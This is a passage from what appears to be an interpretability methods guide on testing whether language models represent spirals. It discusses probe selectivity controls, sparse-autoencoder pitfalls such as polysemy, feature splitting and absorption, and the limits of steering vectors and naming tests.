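A probe that scored 92% on spirals and 88% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 4 points. Barez and colleagues point out that one then can't tell whether the probe used the intended structure or a spurious feature. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the model's representations. For labelling parts of speech, their linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which favours a linear probe for spirals too.

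The random labels should be designed to control for the likely confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, the probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had evidently detected more than position. For spirals, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among texts of the same form and length.

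Low selectivity doesn't prove that a representation is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe still learned 74% of these labels, compared with 94% of the real ones. When activations clearly identify each word, a probe can easily learn any label attached to that word, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe.

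### Features that merge, split or go missing

Neuronpedia makes it easy to find candidate features by letting users run their own text through a model and see which features are most active. Some features will seem to fit by luck because there are so many. If each of 262,144 features were active on a random half of the texts, about 256 would be active on all five spiral texts and none of five near misses. Real features are active much less often, but the experimenter should still use half of the texts to choose candidates and the other half to test them.

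A feature may also combine several meanings of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and the gap between someone's teeth. For three public SAEs, the table shows how often the strongest feature on the word differed between the two sentences.

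| SAE | Different meanings | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 38% | 6% |
| Pythia 70M | 32% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 26% |

An ideal SAE would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, but different meanings usually had the same strongest feature. In Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature changed about as often when the meaning stayed the same as when it changed. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may concern something other than the word's meaning, so the test may understate what the SAEs distinguish. But the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs come from the same releases as the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B spiral features above, so a feature that is active on both "spiral staircase" and "price spiral" may be responding to the shared word. Only texts without the word can rule this out.

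The opposite problem is splitting, in which an SAE has features for particular cases but none for the general concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no feature for punctuation, and notes that larger dictionaries make this worse. An SAE might have features for spiral galaxies, staircases and shells but none for spirals. The experimenter should also check whether a small group of features together separates spirals from near misses.

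A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained SAEs on artificial data in which a specific feature occurred only when a general one did. When the specific feature was present, the general entry was inactive and the specific entry represented both features. This happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that the activation for a snail shell is the sum of a "spiral" direction and a "shell" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate entries need a total strength of 2, while a single entry pointing between them needs √2, or about 1.41, and both options reconstruct the activation perfectly. With the single entry, the SAE would have a "spiral" feature that was inactive for snail shells, even though the model represented them as spirals.

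A dictionary may also lack a concept entirely. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used an SAE to find curve detectors that earlier work on single neurons had missed, so a failed search may just mean that the method was unsuitable. If no spiral feature appears, the experimenter should try other layers and dictionary sizes and compare the results with those from the probes.

### What successful steering would show

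In a steering test, the experimenter makes a vector from the spiral and circle lists and adds it to the model's activations while the model continues a circle. If the points move outward, the vector affects the pattern. If the same vector also makes a guard in a story end up one floor higher, that is evidence for a direction shared by the lists and the story.

Such a result would still not show that the model normally uses that direction, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues of steering in general. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why behaviour alone can't identify the direction. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activation. If another vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

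J(v + n) = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as well as v. Many directions have little or no effect, so vectors that point in quite different directions can produce the same behaviour.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) developed a stricter test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a model to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited part of the model's internal state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited state rather than giving a fixed answer.

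Ordinary steering failed a weaker version of this test. Shih and colleagues used function vectors to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate words into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without a proper demonstration of the task. Vectors of that typical size had little effect. Inserting the natural activation at that layer produced less than 2% of the improvement from inserting it at all the remaining layers. The vectors therefore changed the answers without recreating the state that the model normally uses.

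The spiral lists allow a similar test. Suppose the experimenter steers towards "circle" after (1,0), (0,2), (−3,0), (0,−4), (5,0). If the model then treats the distance from the origin as constant, the next point should be (0,5) instead of (0,6). If the list already includes (0,6), the same vector should produce (−6,0) instead of (−7,0). A vector that only made the number 5 more likely might give the right answer in the first case but would fail in the second.

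A test of a spiral vector needs random vectors of the same size for comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the lower of these strengths, the share was 23.7 points higher with the intended direction than with the random one. But the study used only one random direction, so a test for spirals should use many, as well as vectors for other shapes.

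The experimenter should also add and subtract each vector. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions that were reliably more active when a concept was present but suppressed the concept when added. If the "spiral" vector made a model draw circles, it could be one of these directions.

Steering may also fail on a concept that the model represents. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, for five kinds of fact in Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could read the answer from a middle layer with a score above 0.7, while a linear readout scored zero and steering had no effect. A model could likewise represent spirals in a form that adding one vector does not change.

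### Testing the name

To test naming, the experimenter shows the model each text and asks what pattern it follows, without offering options. How often the model answers "spiral" for near misses matters as much as how often it does so for spirals. Answers such as "helix" for the tower should count as correct under the looser definition. For wages, "feedback loop" would also be reasonable, so the experimenter could also ask which shape the process resembles. The experimenter could use the logit lens or a natural language autoencoder to look for the name before the model answers, although the autoencoder might introduce the word on its own.

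Researchers can test a vision-language model with no pattern in the input. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a model a plain white image, adds a feature's vector inside the vision encoder and has the language model describe the image. The same method could be used with a vector made from drawn spirals. If the model answered "spiral", and did not give that answer with vectors made from circles and concentric rings, this would show that the internal state was enough to produce the name.
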